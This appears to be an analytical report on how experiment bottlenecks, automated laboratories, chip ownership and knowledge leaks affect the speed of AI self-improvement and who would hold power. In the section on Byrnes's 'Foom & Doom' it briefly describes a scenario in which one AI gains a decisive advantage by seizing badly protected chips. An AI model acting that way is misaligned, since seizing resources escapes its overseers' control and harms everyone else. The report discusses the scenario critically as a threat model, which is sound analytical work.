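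The savings tend to grow with the number of variables and are largest early in a project. The quality advantage over random search peaks at about 10 to 20 experiments per variable. After that, random search catches up, because the order of experiments matters less once a laboratory has tried most of the possibilities.

### More experiments per day

A robot can work all 168 hours of the week, while a person works about 40, so a robot working at the same speed can do about four times as much. *A mobile robotic chemist* (Burger et al., 2020) describes one such robot at the University of Liverpool, which moved around an ordinary laboratory and used equipment designed for people. In eight days it ran 688 experiments on mixtures that use light to produce hydrogen from water, and it found one six times as active as those it started with.

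Running tests side by side speeds up experiments further. *The convergent laboratory* (2026) describes a system that tests 30 catalysts for converting carbon dioxide in two hours, an average of one every four minutes.

A laboratory can also collect more data from each reaction. In a continuous-flow system, chemicals react as they travel through a thin tube. Normally, software sets the conditions, waits for the output to settle, takes one measurement and starts again. Fernando Delgado-Licona and colleagues (2025), at North Carolina State University, kept changing the conditions, measured the output as often as every half second, and then worked out which conditions had produced each reading. This gave them at least ten times as much data as the usual method when making quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light. The technique works because the reaction is fast and an instrument can measure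 it through the wall of the tube, so it doesn't extend to a powder that has to bake in a furnace.

A-Lab, at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, works with powders of that kind. It weighs and mixes them, heats them in one of four furnaces and identifies the product with X-rays. In 2023 it ran for 17 days and tried 353 recipes, about 21 a day. The corrected text of *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reports that A-Lab made 36 of its 57 target compounds.

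Most of those successes came from recipes that software had adapted from published ones. The closed loop improved the yield for nine targets, six of which had produced nothing at first. It also avoided some experiments by recording which pairs of ingredients had reacted and what they formed. When two recipes led to the same intermediate compounds, A-Lab did not have to follow both to the end, which reduced the number of possible recipes by up to 80%.

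A-Lab kept its samples at full temperature for only four hours. Slow reactions were a problem for 11 of the 17 targets it clearly failed to make, and longer heating might have produced some of them. When people reground some of the failed samples and heated them to higher temperatures, they made two more compounds. A furnace that heats each sample for longer handles fewer samples a day, so the short heating time raised the rate of experiments but made some of them less likely to succeed.

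*Robots run the experiments. Grad students fix them from bed* (Sisson, 2026) reports that A-Lab now works at roughly 100 times the speed of a human researcher. This is the largest speedup claimed for a whole physical laboratory in the recent evidence, but the article does not explain what was timed or who the human was. It also describes graduate students who get an alert at night when a rack jams or a sample spills and try to fix the fault remotely. Reliability problems also affect other systems. R&D World reports that AutoLabs, which turns a chemist's plain-language request into robot instructions, could physically complete only two of its five test experiments.

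### What did A-Lab make?

Szymanski and colleagues originally reported that A-Lab had made 41 novel compounds. *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the results, including two compounds made with human help, and concluded that none of the compounds was new.

Leeman and colleagues had two main objections, the first of which concerned the X-ray analysis. X-rays scattered by a crystal form a pattern that depends on how its atoms are arranged, and A-Lab's software looked for the expected pattern in each sample. They found that the automatic fits were often poor and that a mixture of known compounds sometimes explained the data better. The second objection concerned disorder. The databases that supplied A-Lab's targets contain idealised crystals in which every element has its own fixed positions, but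 in real materials two elements often share the same positions at random. They thought two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds.

In their 2026 *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues accepted part of this criticism. They explained that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily to science. They also reanalysed the X-ray patterns by hand, confirmed 36 of 40 reported successes and called the other four inconclusive. They removed another compound because it had been in the training data by mistake.

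The two groups still disagree, partly because the corrected article counts a partly disordered version of a target as a success. That standard is fair for testing whether A-Lab can work out how to make a compound without a recipe, but not for testing discovery, where Leeman and colleagues were largely right. The robots ran for 17 days, but correcting the account of what they had made took more than two years. Experiment throughput counts only useful information, so faster experiments are worth much less if people cannot trust the automatic interpretation of the results.

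### Thirty-six thousand reactions in six months

The best-documented recent case is a collaboration between OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* (Smith, Wong and colleagues) describes how GPT-5 searched for a cheaper way to make proteins without living cells. The method mixes the contents of broken-up bacteria with DNA, salts, sugars and other ingredients. There are too many possible mixtures to test them all.

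GPT-5 designed plates with 384 wells, usually holding 78 mixtures with four copies of each. A program checked that the laboratory could carry out each design. Robots filled the wells, kept the plates warm and measured how brightly the mixtures glowed, since the test protein is fluorescent. GPT-5 then used the data to design the next round. In six months the laboratory tested 36,000 mixtures. The best one produced protein for $422 a gram, 40% less than the previous record of $698, and its yield was 27% higher.

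This improved on published human work, but we can't tell how much the AI contributed, because no chemists or simpler software worked on the same problem with the same robots. Results also jumped in the fourth round, after several changes at once. GPT-5 had received internet access, data analysis software and the paper that described the previous record, while Ginkgo's staff had improved the DNA and the bacterial extract. For the first three rounds, a second AI model had graded GPT-5's designs, but some of the best mixtures came from designs with low grades.

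Reactions usually ran for 20 hours, and a robot can't shorten them much without changing the chemistry. The six rounds took six months, an average of about 30 days each, and the last three took about 20 days each. If all the plates in a 20-day round could react at the same time, the reactions would take up only 4% of the round. A laboratory that did everything else instantly would then be 24 times as fast.

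So these experiments ran far slower than nature allows. Loosemore and Goertzel argued in 2011 that this is true of most research, and they seem to be right in this case. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) says that "in much of life science, the bottleneck is iteration", and the project supports this for small reactions that glow when they work. But Smith and colleagues also report that most of the cost of such a laboratory is reagents and consumables rather than staff, so running many more experiments would still be expensive.

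### Waits that robots barely shorten

An automated laboratory still has to wait for cells to grow. *E. coli* bacteria can double in about 20 minutes, so a thousandfold increase takes a little over three hours. Human cells in a dish often need about a day to double, so the same increase takes about ten days.

Ageing tests are slower still. If a battery takes two hours to charge and discharge, a thousand cycles take 83 days. Predicting the result early can sometimes avoid most of that wait. Peter Attia and colleagues (2020) searched for ways to charge batteries quickly without wearing them out. Their software estimated each battery's lifetime from its first 100 cycles and chose which of 224 charging methods to test next. The search took 16 days. They estimated that it would have taken more than 500 days if they had run every test to the end. This is excellent evidence that it may be possible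 to shorten a wait that looks fixed. But the software had learned to predict lifetimes from batteries that Attia and several colleagues had run to failure in an earlier study, so its predictions might be wrong for a battery that wears out in a new way.

Chipmaking is especially relevant because robots already do most of it. Automated carriers move silicon wafers from machine to machine, but an advanced wafer still takes roughly three months to go through hundreds of steps. If engineers need four complete runs to perfect a new process, and each depends on the last, the work takes about a year. They save time by sending test wafers through only the steps they want to study and by moving urgent wafers to the front of each queue. Finished chips then go through reliability tests, which often include 1,000 hours (about six weeks) at high temperature to imitate years of use.

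Some clinical trials can be sped up much more than others. A trial that measures five-year survival takes five years, unless doctors accept an earlier sign that the treatment works. A trial that counts infections can finish much sooner if it enrolls more people. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their Covid-19 vaccine in July 2020 and had their final efficacy result in November, because they enrolled more than 43,000 people during a fast-spreading epidemic. But enrolling more people could not have shown by November how well the vaccine would protect people two years later.

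Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, points out that biomedical tests are slow and expensive, and that each gives only part of the answer. If a result fits several explanations, the laboratory has to run another round of tests and wait again.

### Robots that learn by trying

Robots need physical experience to learn physical skills. In 2016, Lerrel Pinto and Abhinav Gupta used about 50,000 attempts to teach a robot to grasp objects, which took 700 hours of robot time. That is 29 days for one robot working without a break, or 10 hours for 70 robots. Adding robots shortens the wait, but somebody still has to pay for the 700 hours of robot time, repair the machines and put the objects back.

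*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* explains why practice is harder for a robot than for a program. Practice changes the conditions of the experiment, because grippers wear out, sensors drift and objects break. An automatic check may also record a light touch as a firm grip, and the robot then learns to repeat the light touch. Even when robots can collect their own data, the gains are often modest and soon level off.

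Simulation saves much of the time that physical trials take. AI systems can write the rules for scoring a robot's practice attempts, test those rules in simulation, and use real robots only for the most promising versions. This works well when the simulation models contact and friction accurately, but these tend to be the weakest parts of grasping simulations.

For recursive self-improvement, a robot system has to improve the way it learns as well as its skills. Han, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, set out four levels of evidence for this:

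- The robot adapts during one attempt and then forgets.
- It keeps what it learned and does better on later tasks.
- The system changes its own learning procedure and goes on using the new version.
- The new procedure produces more learning than the old one from the same starting point, with the same resources.

The highest level takes a lot of robot time to demonstrate. If one training run takes 700 robot hours, comparing two procedures with five runs each takes 7,000 hours, or nearly ten months on a single robot. This would test only one improvement, and recursion also requires the improved system to make the next one. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* finds that some physical robots have improved their learning procedures, but that no study it reviewed has isolated a gain from recursion itself. The evidence may be missing mainly because the experiment takes so long, rather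 than because it would fail.

### How large a speed-up is documented?

The evidence for faster work is strongest for experiments that take seconds or hours, use small samples and give a result that an instrument can read automatically. For these, good software typically needs about a sixth as many experiments as random search, though its advantage over a human expert is less certain. Better equipment can also collect at least ten times as much data each day. Multiplying the two gains gives a factor of 60, but no study in the review by Adesiji and colleagues timed a whole project against a skilled human team with a similar budget, and the hundredfold figure for A-Lab can't replace that comparison.

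Automated synthesis has not considerably changed the overall rate of discovery in materials science, which suggests that gains of this size are either uncommon or do not carry through to useful products. *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery* (2026) reports that computers predict new materials orders of magnitude faster than laboratories can make them. One reason discovery has not sped up more is that published recipes often leave out details that decide whether a synthesis works, so neither people nor AI systems can learn them by reading. Self-driving laboratories are also still rare, and their effect could grow as more of them open.

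Automated laboratories would probably speed up the early stage of AI hardware development, but the rest would stay slow. A laboratory might find a heat-conducting insulator for stacked chips in weeks instead of years. Chipmakers would then have to fit it into a manufacturing process through trials that take three months each.

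## Who can run the experiments?

In 1986 Georg Bednorz and Alex Müller, physicists at IBM's laboratory near Zurich, found a ceramic that loses all electrical resistance at a higher temperature than any material then known. Making it took a furnace and fairly ordinary chemicals, which many laboratories already had. Within months, groups in Tokyo, Houston and Beijing had confirmed the result, and early in 1987 a team from Texas and Alabama made a related ceramic that loses its resistance when cooled with cheap liquid nitrogen. No theory predicted which ceramics would do this, so progress depended on experiments, and many groups contributed because trying a new mixture cost little.

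Chipmaking depends on experiments just as much, yet it has become concentrated in fewer companies. In the early 2000s about two dozen companies made chips at the most advanced level of the time. Each new generation needed more expensive equipment and longer development, so most of them gave up, and only TSMC, Samsung and Intel remain. The number of actors in a field therefore depends more on what the apparatus costs and who controls it than on the need for experiments.

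### Sharing one machine

Expensive equipment can still have many users if its owners agree to share it. The Large Hadron Collider, a 27-kilometre ring under the border between France and Switzerland, is the only existing machine that can produce Higgs bosons. It belongs to CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, which 25 member states run together. They fund it roughly in proportion to national income, and each has one vote on its governing council. CERN's founding treaty forbids military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results. A 2015 paper that measured the mass of the Higgs boson, using combined data from two of the collider's detectors, listed more than 5,000 authors.

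Governments found this arrangement fairly easy to accept, since none of them wanted to pay for such machines alone and the Higgs boson had no commercial or military use. But AI experiments have obvious uses of both kinds, and companies already pay for them alone. Shared ownership can also shut people out. In 2024 CERN ended its cooperation with Russia because of the invasion of Ukraine, and about 500 scientists linked to Russian institutes lost access.

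Private companies run leading-edge chipmaking. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) finds that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes almost every leading AI chip. Many companies contribute to better chips by sending TSMC their designs. But TSMC alone runs the experiments that improve its manufacturing process, and it keeps most of what it learns secret. TSMC depends on ASML, a Dutch company and the only seller of machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the finest patterns on chips. Each machine costs roughly $200 million or more, and the Dutch government does not let ASML sell them to China.

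CERN's member governments vote on its plans, so a physicist who dislikes those plans can lobby one of these governments. Chip designers have no similar way to influence TSMC's plans and can only try Samsung or Intel instead.

### Who has the chips

The computing power for AI experiments is also privately owned, but it has more owners. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) that Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71%, up from 63% in early 2024. Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, less than any one of those five.

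AI computing power is also concentrated by country. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022, 72% of it has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. The earlier 5% figure leaves out smuggled chips, which may explain part of the difference between the two Chinese figures. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 Nvidia H100 chips into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's AI computing power.

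A developer's ability to run experiments depends on the chips it can use, whether or not it owns them. The table gives Epoch AI's median estimates for the five largest developers.

| Developer | Computing power used in December 2025, in H100 equivalents | Who mainly owns the chips |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google |
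| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.0 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | SpaceX |

The margins of error are wide, and DeepMind may well have had more than OpenAI. But the largest of the five used less than three times as much as the smallest, so at the end of 2025 no developer had anything close to CERN's monopoly on producing Higgs bosons.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these five together used less than half of the world's working AI chips. The rest were used for work such as choosing posts and advertisements for social media, running open-weight models, and serving smaller developers. Newcomers might be able to draw on this large supply, but it could disappear quickly. If OpenAI and Anthropic have 20% of the world's computing power between them and that share grows by a third each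 year, it will double in two and a half years and reach about 80% in five.

The largest tests need many chips in one place, and few sites are big enough. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* puts the New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Amazon runs for Anthropic, at about 1,037 megawatts in November, compared with the roughly 800 megawatts San Diego uses on average. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee had 946 megawatts, and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity.

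Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024. At that rate, a country that built a record-sized site and then stopped would have about a tenth of the computing power of the largest site two years later. Germany, Japan and France have long been leaders in scientific supercomputing, but Epoch AI reports that by May 2025 they had only a marginal role in AI clusters, largely because technology companies had come to dominate the field.

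Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power sold each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. This growth could let more actors run experiments, but AI chips also need memory, which is scarce. Herbst (2026), in *Memory chip CEO warns 2027 shortage will be so bad*, reports that the contract price of one common memory chip rose from $8.70 in October 2025 to $48 in September 2026. The head of Team Group, a Taiwanese memory maker, told investors that the company could not get enough supply even with contracts. SK Hynix, one of the three biggest producers, expects the shortage to last until 2030 and has already committed more than half of its 2027 and 2028 output under long-term agreements.

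The extra money has bought little extra memory. TechRadar's *Memory price skyrockets* cites an estimate that worldwide revenue from DRAM, the main working memory in computers, rose 369% in a year while shipments rose only about 4%. So buyers were paying about four and a half times as much for each unit, mostly because they were outbidding one another for a nearly fixed supply. That favours companies that can sign large contracts years ahead over universities that have to apply for a grant before they can buy.

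### Robots cost less than data centres

Automated laboratories have much more varied owners. A-Lab belongs to a national laboratory of the US Department of Energy. Ginkgo Bioworks, whose robots carried out GPT-5's protein experiments, is a commercial company. In 2023 the Canadian government gave the University of Toronto's Acceleration Consortium 200 million Canadian dollars, largely to build self-driving laboratories. Carnegie Mellon University worked with the company Emerald Cloud Lab to build its $40 million "cloud lab", where machines carry out instructions that researchers send over the internet.

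Governments are also starting larger programmes. The White House launched the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025, directing the Department of Energy to link its supercomputers and scientific data and to review which of its facilities could run experiments directed by AI. AI developers also want their own laboratories. Google DeepMind announced in December 2025 that it would open an automated materials laboratory in Britain.

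Price partly explains this variety. Anthropic agreed in 2026 to rent SpaceX's Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year, according to Epoch AI. That is about $41 million a day, roughly what Carnegie Mellon's whole laboratory cost. Many universities and most governments can afford an automated laboratory.

Remote access lets even more people run experiments, since a chemist without robots can order an experiment on somebody else's. But whoever owns the laboratory sets the prices, decides whose experiments run first, and can turn orders away. A small group that discovered a better material for AI chips would still need a factory like TSMC's to try it out.

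### Slower loops with more owners

In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill make the best case for linking slow progress to shared power. They describe three feedback loops, in which AI can write better AI software, design better chips and, with robots, build more chip factories. They expect AI to take over the work in that order, since software is entirely digital and building factories involves a huge variety of physical jobs. Each loop would add to the earlier ones, so AI would still be improving software when it began to improve chips.

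| What AI improves | Longest delay | Chance that progress accelerates | Who would hold power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software only | About 3 months to train a new model | 50% | Owners of today's chips and the best algorithms, possibly one company |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to adapt factories and make enough new chips | 75% | The same owners, with indirect power for chip suppliers in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands |
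| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build new factories | 90% | Many companies and countries, probably including China and the Gulf states |

The percentages are very rough. They apply only if AI already does all the work in question, and they leave out regulation and conflict. They get higher with each row of the table because each added loop gives AI another way to speed itself up, and because doubling the number of robots that build robots and factories should roughly double what they can build.

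The pattern fits well with the claim that needing experiments would slow AI self-improvement and spread it across many actors. If software alone is enough, progress is fast and the companies with the most chips control it. If AI also needs new chips and factories, progress starts more slowly and the leader needs many others to cooperate. China and the Gulf states enter at the last stage because they can expand industry quickly, with fewer regulatory obstacles.

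Power would spread because different companies in different countries own different parts of the supply chain, not because of the delay itself, and that ownership could change. A chip factory takes years to build whether it has one owner or a hundred. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) indirectly makes the same point by recommending that institutions ensure that data centres and essential parts of the chip supply chain are spread across democratic countries, which would hardly be necessary if slow experiments were enough to spread them.

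Supplying something that AI developers need also gives a company less power than having the technology itself. ASML can delay a customer's plans by refusing to deliver, but this does not give ASML an advanced AI system. If the supply chain consists of a dozen monopolies, any of them can refuse to supply the leader, which is a real check on it but not the same as having a dozen rivals of similar strength.

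Even the slower loops spread power only if the software loop slows fairly early. In one scenario that Davidson and colleagues find plausible, a software explosion raises effective compute about a thousandfold and then slows, so the leader has to wait for new hardware and bargain with its suppliers. In another, software alone brings at least a millionfold gain within months, and the resulting AI shortens the delays in chipmaking. Suppliers would then be negotiating with a company whose AI might soon let it do without them.

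### A strong bottleneck or many participants

The claim has a more basic problem within AI research. Suppose a final training run uses 100,000 chips for 100 days. The table shows how many tests three actors could run each year if they used all their chips for testing.

| Size of a useful test, compared with the final run | Developer with 1,000,000 chips | National programme with 10,000 chips | University with 1,000 chips |
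|---|---|---|---|
| Full size | 36 | 1 every 2.7 years | 1 every 27 years |
| A hundredth | 3,650 | 36 | 3 or 4 |
| A thousandth | 36,500 | 365 | 36 |

If only full-sized tests are informative, the need for experiments severely limits AI research, but the university can't take part and the national programme barely can. If tests at a thousandth of full size are enough, the university can take part, but a developer that can run 36,500 of them a year is hardly short of experiments. Evidence that experiments would slow self-improvement therefore tends to weaken the case that they would spread it across many actors, and vice versa. Whitfill and Wu's two estimates disagree about whether near-frontier tests are essential, so both possibilities remain open.

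The large developer can run a thousand times as many tests as the university in every row, but the value of those extra tests varies. If the 30 best ideas matter more than the next 30,000, a university with good judgment could keep making important discoveries. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the Allen Institute for AI, a small nonprofit developer, matches Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer parameters, thanks to careful selection and cleaning of its training data. This shows that a developer with a modest budget can make useful discoveries about efficiency. It is weaker evidence that small groups can reach new capabilities first, since Grok 4 already existed and the match covers only some benchmarks.

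The middle row fits the claim best. Tests at a hundredth of full size might still be scarce enough to slow the leader a little, and a well-funded national programme could run dozens of them. Gains that appear only at large scale would weaken this case, because the programme would miss some of the most important ideas.

Slow but cheap tests would avoid this conflict. If a discovery needs ten three-month tests in a row, rich and poor actors alike would wait two and a half years, although a rich one could follow many lines of research at once. Chip reliability tests are a bit like this, since they cost little compared with the factory that made the chips. In AI software, though, the slow tests are mostly the large training runs, which are also the expensive ones.

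### Renting, private data and refusals to sell

Because companies can rent chips, owning them matters less for running experiments. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, but both became leading AI developers. Companies even rent to rivals, as when Anthropic's deal for Colossus 1 gave it the equivalent of about 300,000 H100 chips from a company that develops a competing model. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad, and Epoch AI's ownership figures don't count these rentals.

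In principle, anybody with money can rent chips and run a frontier experiment for a few months without building a data centre. But almost nobody can afford to, and the price of an hour on an AI chip rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Chip owners could also stop renting them out. Google rents chips to Anthropic while developing its own models, and if Google came to believe that an intelligence explosion had begun, it might consider using the chips itself much more valuable than the rent. Long contracts would protect renters for a while.

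Data that only certain companies or countries hold offer a better way out of the dilemma, because they could be severely scarce and still have many owners. AI developers can generate the data they need to automate their own software research, because they see everything their engineers do. Davidson and colleagues note that chip specialists, by contrast, pass much of their knowledge from master to apprentice and do not work for AI developers. A company with a million AI chips might therefore still need TSMC's records and engineers. Similar arguments apply to hospitals, mines and power companies. But this supports the claim only at the stages where AI needs such data, and an owner could concentrate power by selling its data exclusively to one developer.

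Refusals to sell also have mixed effects on how many actors can run experiments. A chipmaker with several large customers has a good commercial reason to keep them all in business, since a single surviving customer could dictate prices. Governments, however, have blocked sales to limit who gets computing power. American export controls restrict what Huawei can build, and Epoch AI expects the company to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. Chips are still smuggled into China, as the smuggling estimates show, but the controls have probably made frontier experiments rarer there.

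A supplier's refusal to sell chips also works slowly, because it stops only future deliveries and the company can keep using the chips it already has. If a software intelligence explosion lasted a year, a threat to withhold the next year's chips might not matter much.

### A breakthrough on one graphics card

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, expects almost the reverse of the claim. In Byrnes (2025), *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that large language models will never become superintelligent and that somebody will eventually find a different method, closer to how the human brain learns. His main evidence is that a fairly small genome specifies the brain's design, and that people with essentially that one design invented farming, computers and rockets. He infers that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that nobody has found yet.

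Byrnes guesses that the new method could train a human-level AI with about as much computing power as one consumer gaming card. Once it did anything impressive, reaching superintelligence might take 0 to 30 person-years of further research. He contrasts this with the millions of person-years that the same stretch takes in the forecast *AI 2027*. He estimates that the method would go from seeming irrelevant to producing superintelligence in at most two years, possibly much less, even if the AI never works on improving itself.

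Tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train such a system. Byrnes nevertheless expects one AI, rather than the team that built it, to gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to overrule everyone else. In this scenario, a sudden jump in ability would let the first system gain a great deal, for example by taking over badly protected chips and exploiting profitable opportunities that nobody had noticed, and each gain would help it make the next.

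If Byrnes is right, almost everyone could have access to experiments and power could still end up in one place. Even if his numbers are wrong, this possibility shows that wide access to experiments does not guarantee many winners. The numbers rest almost entirely on his reading of how the brain computes. In the comments on *Foom & Doom 1*, one critic says that a 30-page guide could explain the simple core of modern language models, yet today's systems took many years of research to reach. The critic adds that developers might combine a new method with language models, which would make the change more gradual.

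Another commenter roughly estimates that training with about as much computation as a human brain performs in a lifetime cost perhaps $200,000 in 2025 and might cost $30,000 five years later. That is far more than the price of a gaming card but well within a university's budget, so Byrnes's point about wide access does not depend on his most extreme guess.

Byrnes's assumption that a small group would find the method now looks less certain. He compares the missing idea to the solution of a famous mathematical problem, which may be short and still elude everyone for decades. Since he wrote, AI agents have solved several such problems, and the fluid-flow proof took about 10,000 agents. He expects language models to remain research tools, like search engines. If they can find the new method themselves, the search could take an enormous amount of computing power, even if the method needs very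 little. The developers with the most chips would then have the best chance of finding it first.

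## How quickly does one developer's knowledge reach the others?

An actor that can't afford an experiment can still benefit from it if the result gets out. Even if a few companies own most of the chips, many actors could therefore advance together, provided that knowledge leaks quickly. It passes from one AI developer to another in six main ways:

- A developer publishes a method, and others follow the description.
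- A researcher changes employer and takes along what she remembers, including which ideas failed.
- A developer releases a model's weights (its trained parameters), and others run the model or train it further without paying for the original training.
- A rival puts a great many questions to a model and trains its own model on the answers, which is called distillation.
- A spy or hacker steals code, documents or weights.
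- A developer announces that something works, and rivals who had doubted it start trying. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) compares this to the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister was the first to run one, in May 1954, and John Landy ran a faster one 46 days later.

A downloaded model gives its new owner an ability at once but doesn't reveal what its developer tried and rejected. Distillation passes on only what the rival's model can already do. A group that wants to make the next advance itself also needs to know how others built their models, which it learns mostly from papers, people and stolen files.

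Staff can move easily between developers in California, where courts do not enforce contracts that ban people from joining a competitor. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. But this movement doesn't mainly help the developers that are behind. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for purchasing power, and that researchers often leave poorer institutions for richer ones. Theft is harder to measure, since a successful thief may never be caught. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer with copying more than 500 confidential files about its AI chips and data centres while secretly working for Chinese companies.

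### Leaks before AI

The economist Edwin Mansfield published the first systematic survey of industrial leaks in 1985, using data from 100 American firms. Rivals generally learned of a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within 12 to 18 months. They generally took no more than about a year to learn in detail how a new product or process worked.

Mansfield measured how soon rivals knew about a development, and copying it took them longer. His earlier 1981 study with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner covered 48 product innovations and found that imitation took about 70% as long as the original development and cost about 65% as much. If a product took three years to develop and its details leaked a year after it was finished, an imitator would match it about three years after the original was finished.

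*How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* (Adams, Clemmons and Stephan, 2006) used citations to measure how quickly science spreads between firms. The most common delay before one firm cited another's scientific papers was 3.3 years, compared with 4.8 years for technology at the same companies. These delays include the time needed to do new work and publish it, so they overstate how long the knowledge took to arrive.

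Rivals can also make the same discovery without any leak. In 1961 the sociologist Robert Merton described 264 multiple discoveries that he had studied with Elinor Barber. Two people or groups had independently made 179 of them, three had made 51, and four or more had made 34. Merton thought that a discovery becomes almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists. His count suggests that such cases are common, but it can't show what share of all discoveries they make up, because he collected known multiples rather than a random sample.

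Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi (1995) came closer to the opposite view in a study of how much nuclear weapons design depends on tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people cannot fully write down. They interviewed designers and compared the histories of national programmes. The designers said that newcomers acquired judgment over years of working with experienced colleagues.

The bombing of Hiroshima revealed the most important secret, that the bomb worked. The Soviet Union also had a detailed description of the plutonium bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs, but it did not test one until 1949. Britain, several of whose scientists had worked at Los Alamos, started its own programme in 1947 and tested a bomb in 1952. The Americans had needed about three years. Making plutonium took up much of this time, so these dates are weak evidence for tacit knowledge, and the interviews are better evidence.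 The dates do show that a rival with the plans can still be years away from building a bomb.

### Reading a lag from release dates

The usual way to measure a lag in AI is to count the days between a rival's public model first reaching a score and the follower releasing a model that matches it. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) does this with an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot, a Chinese company, released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. Nobody had released one by 3 December, so open-weight models were then 93 days behind.

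Because models come out in jumps, the measured lag between a leader and a follower depends on which models are compared. scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* describes three options. Suppose the leader releases a model that scores 100 in January and one that scores 110 in May, and a follower releases a model that scores 105 in August. The lag is seven months if measured from the January model, which the follower has beaten, or three months if measured from the May model, which is still ahead. A straight line between the leader's two scores reaches 105 in March, which gives a lag of five months. Raschka's method corresponds to the three-month answer.

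In early 2026, the best open-weight models were on average about four to seven months behind the leading models, depending on how the lag is defined. Epoch AI calculated the lag for every day from January to 28 May, using the Epoch Capabilities Index. For each day, it found the last date on which the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model, which gave an average lag of four months. The lag rose to six months when Epoch AI required the open-weight model's estimated score to be strictly higher than the older model's. The average difference in score was 8 points, which is almost seven months of progress at the 14 points a year that Epoch AI finds the best models gain.

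The choice of tests matters at least as much. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an Artificial Analysis index and found GLM-5.2 level with a model released 3.4 months earlier. *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found it similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months old.

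CAISI (2026) found a larger discrepancy with another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model was about two months behind the best American models, but on CAISI's it was about eight months behind. CAISI assigns each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and a model succeeds half the time when the two are equal. CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, and some are private, so developers can't tune their models to those.

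*How far behind are open models?* found the same pattern across 17 benchmarks, with open models lagging by 8 to 10 months on private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The private figures are a more trustworthy measure of what a model can do, although there are fewer private benchmarks to check them against.

### Months behind

Governments have paid particular attention to computer attacks. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that leading open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the frontier in the summer of 2026, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 in October.

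| Who is behind whom | Lag | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model behind closed models, December 2026 | 3 months | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model (Amazon's Ergo) behind closed models, December 2026 | 6 months | Raschka |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test | Epoch AI |
| Best open-weight model behind closed models in cyber, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Epoch AI |
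| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind American models, spring 2026 | 8 months | CAISI |
| Chinese models behind American ones, average since 2023 | 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 | Epoch AI |

The leading American companies are closer to each other than that. In Epoch AI's published scores, Google's Gemini 3 Pro reached 153.5 points on 18 November 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 passed that score 23 days later, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 passed it after 79 days. Meta's Muse Spark, from April 2026, was about two months behind the first model to reach its score. Many of the differences are under a point, far less than the margin of error, so the order of the top three means little.

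Some comparisons measure the gap between models in scores rather than time. According to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026), Stanford's AI Index put the best American and Chinese models 2.7% apart. That gap could represent a lag of a few weeks or most of a year, depending on how fast the score rises.

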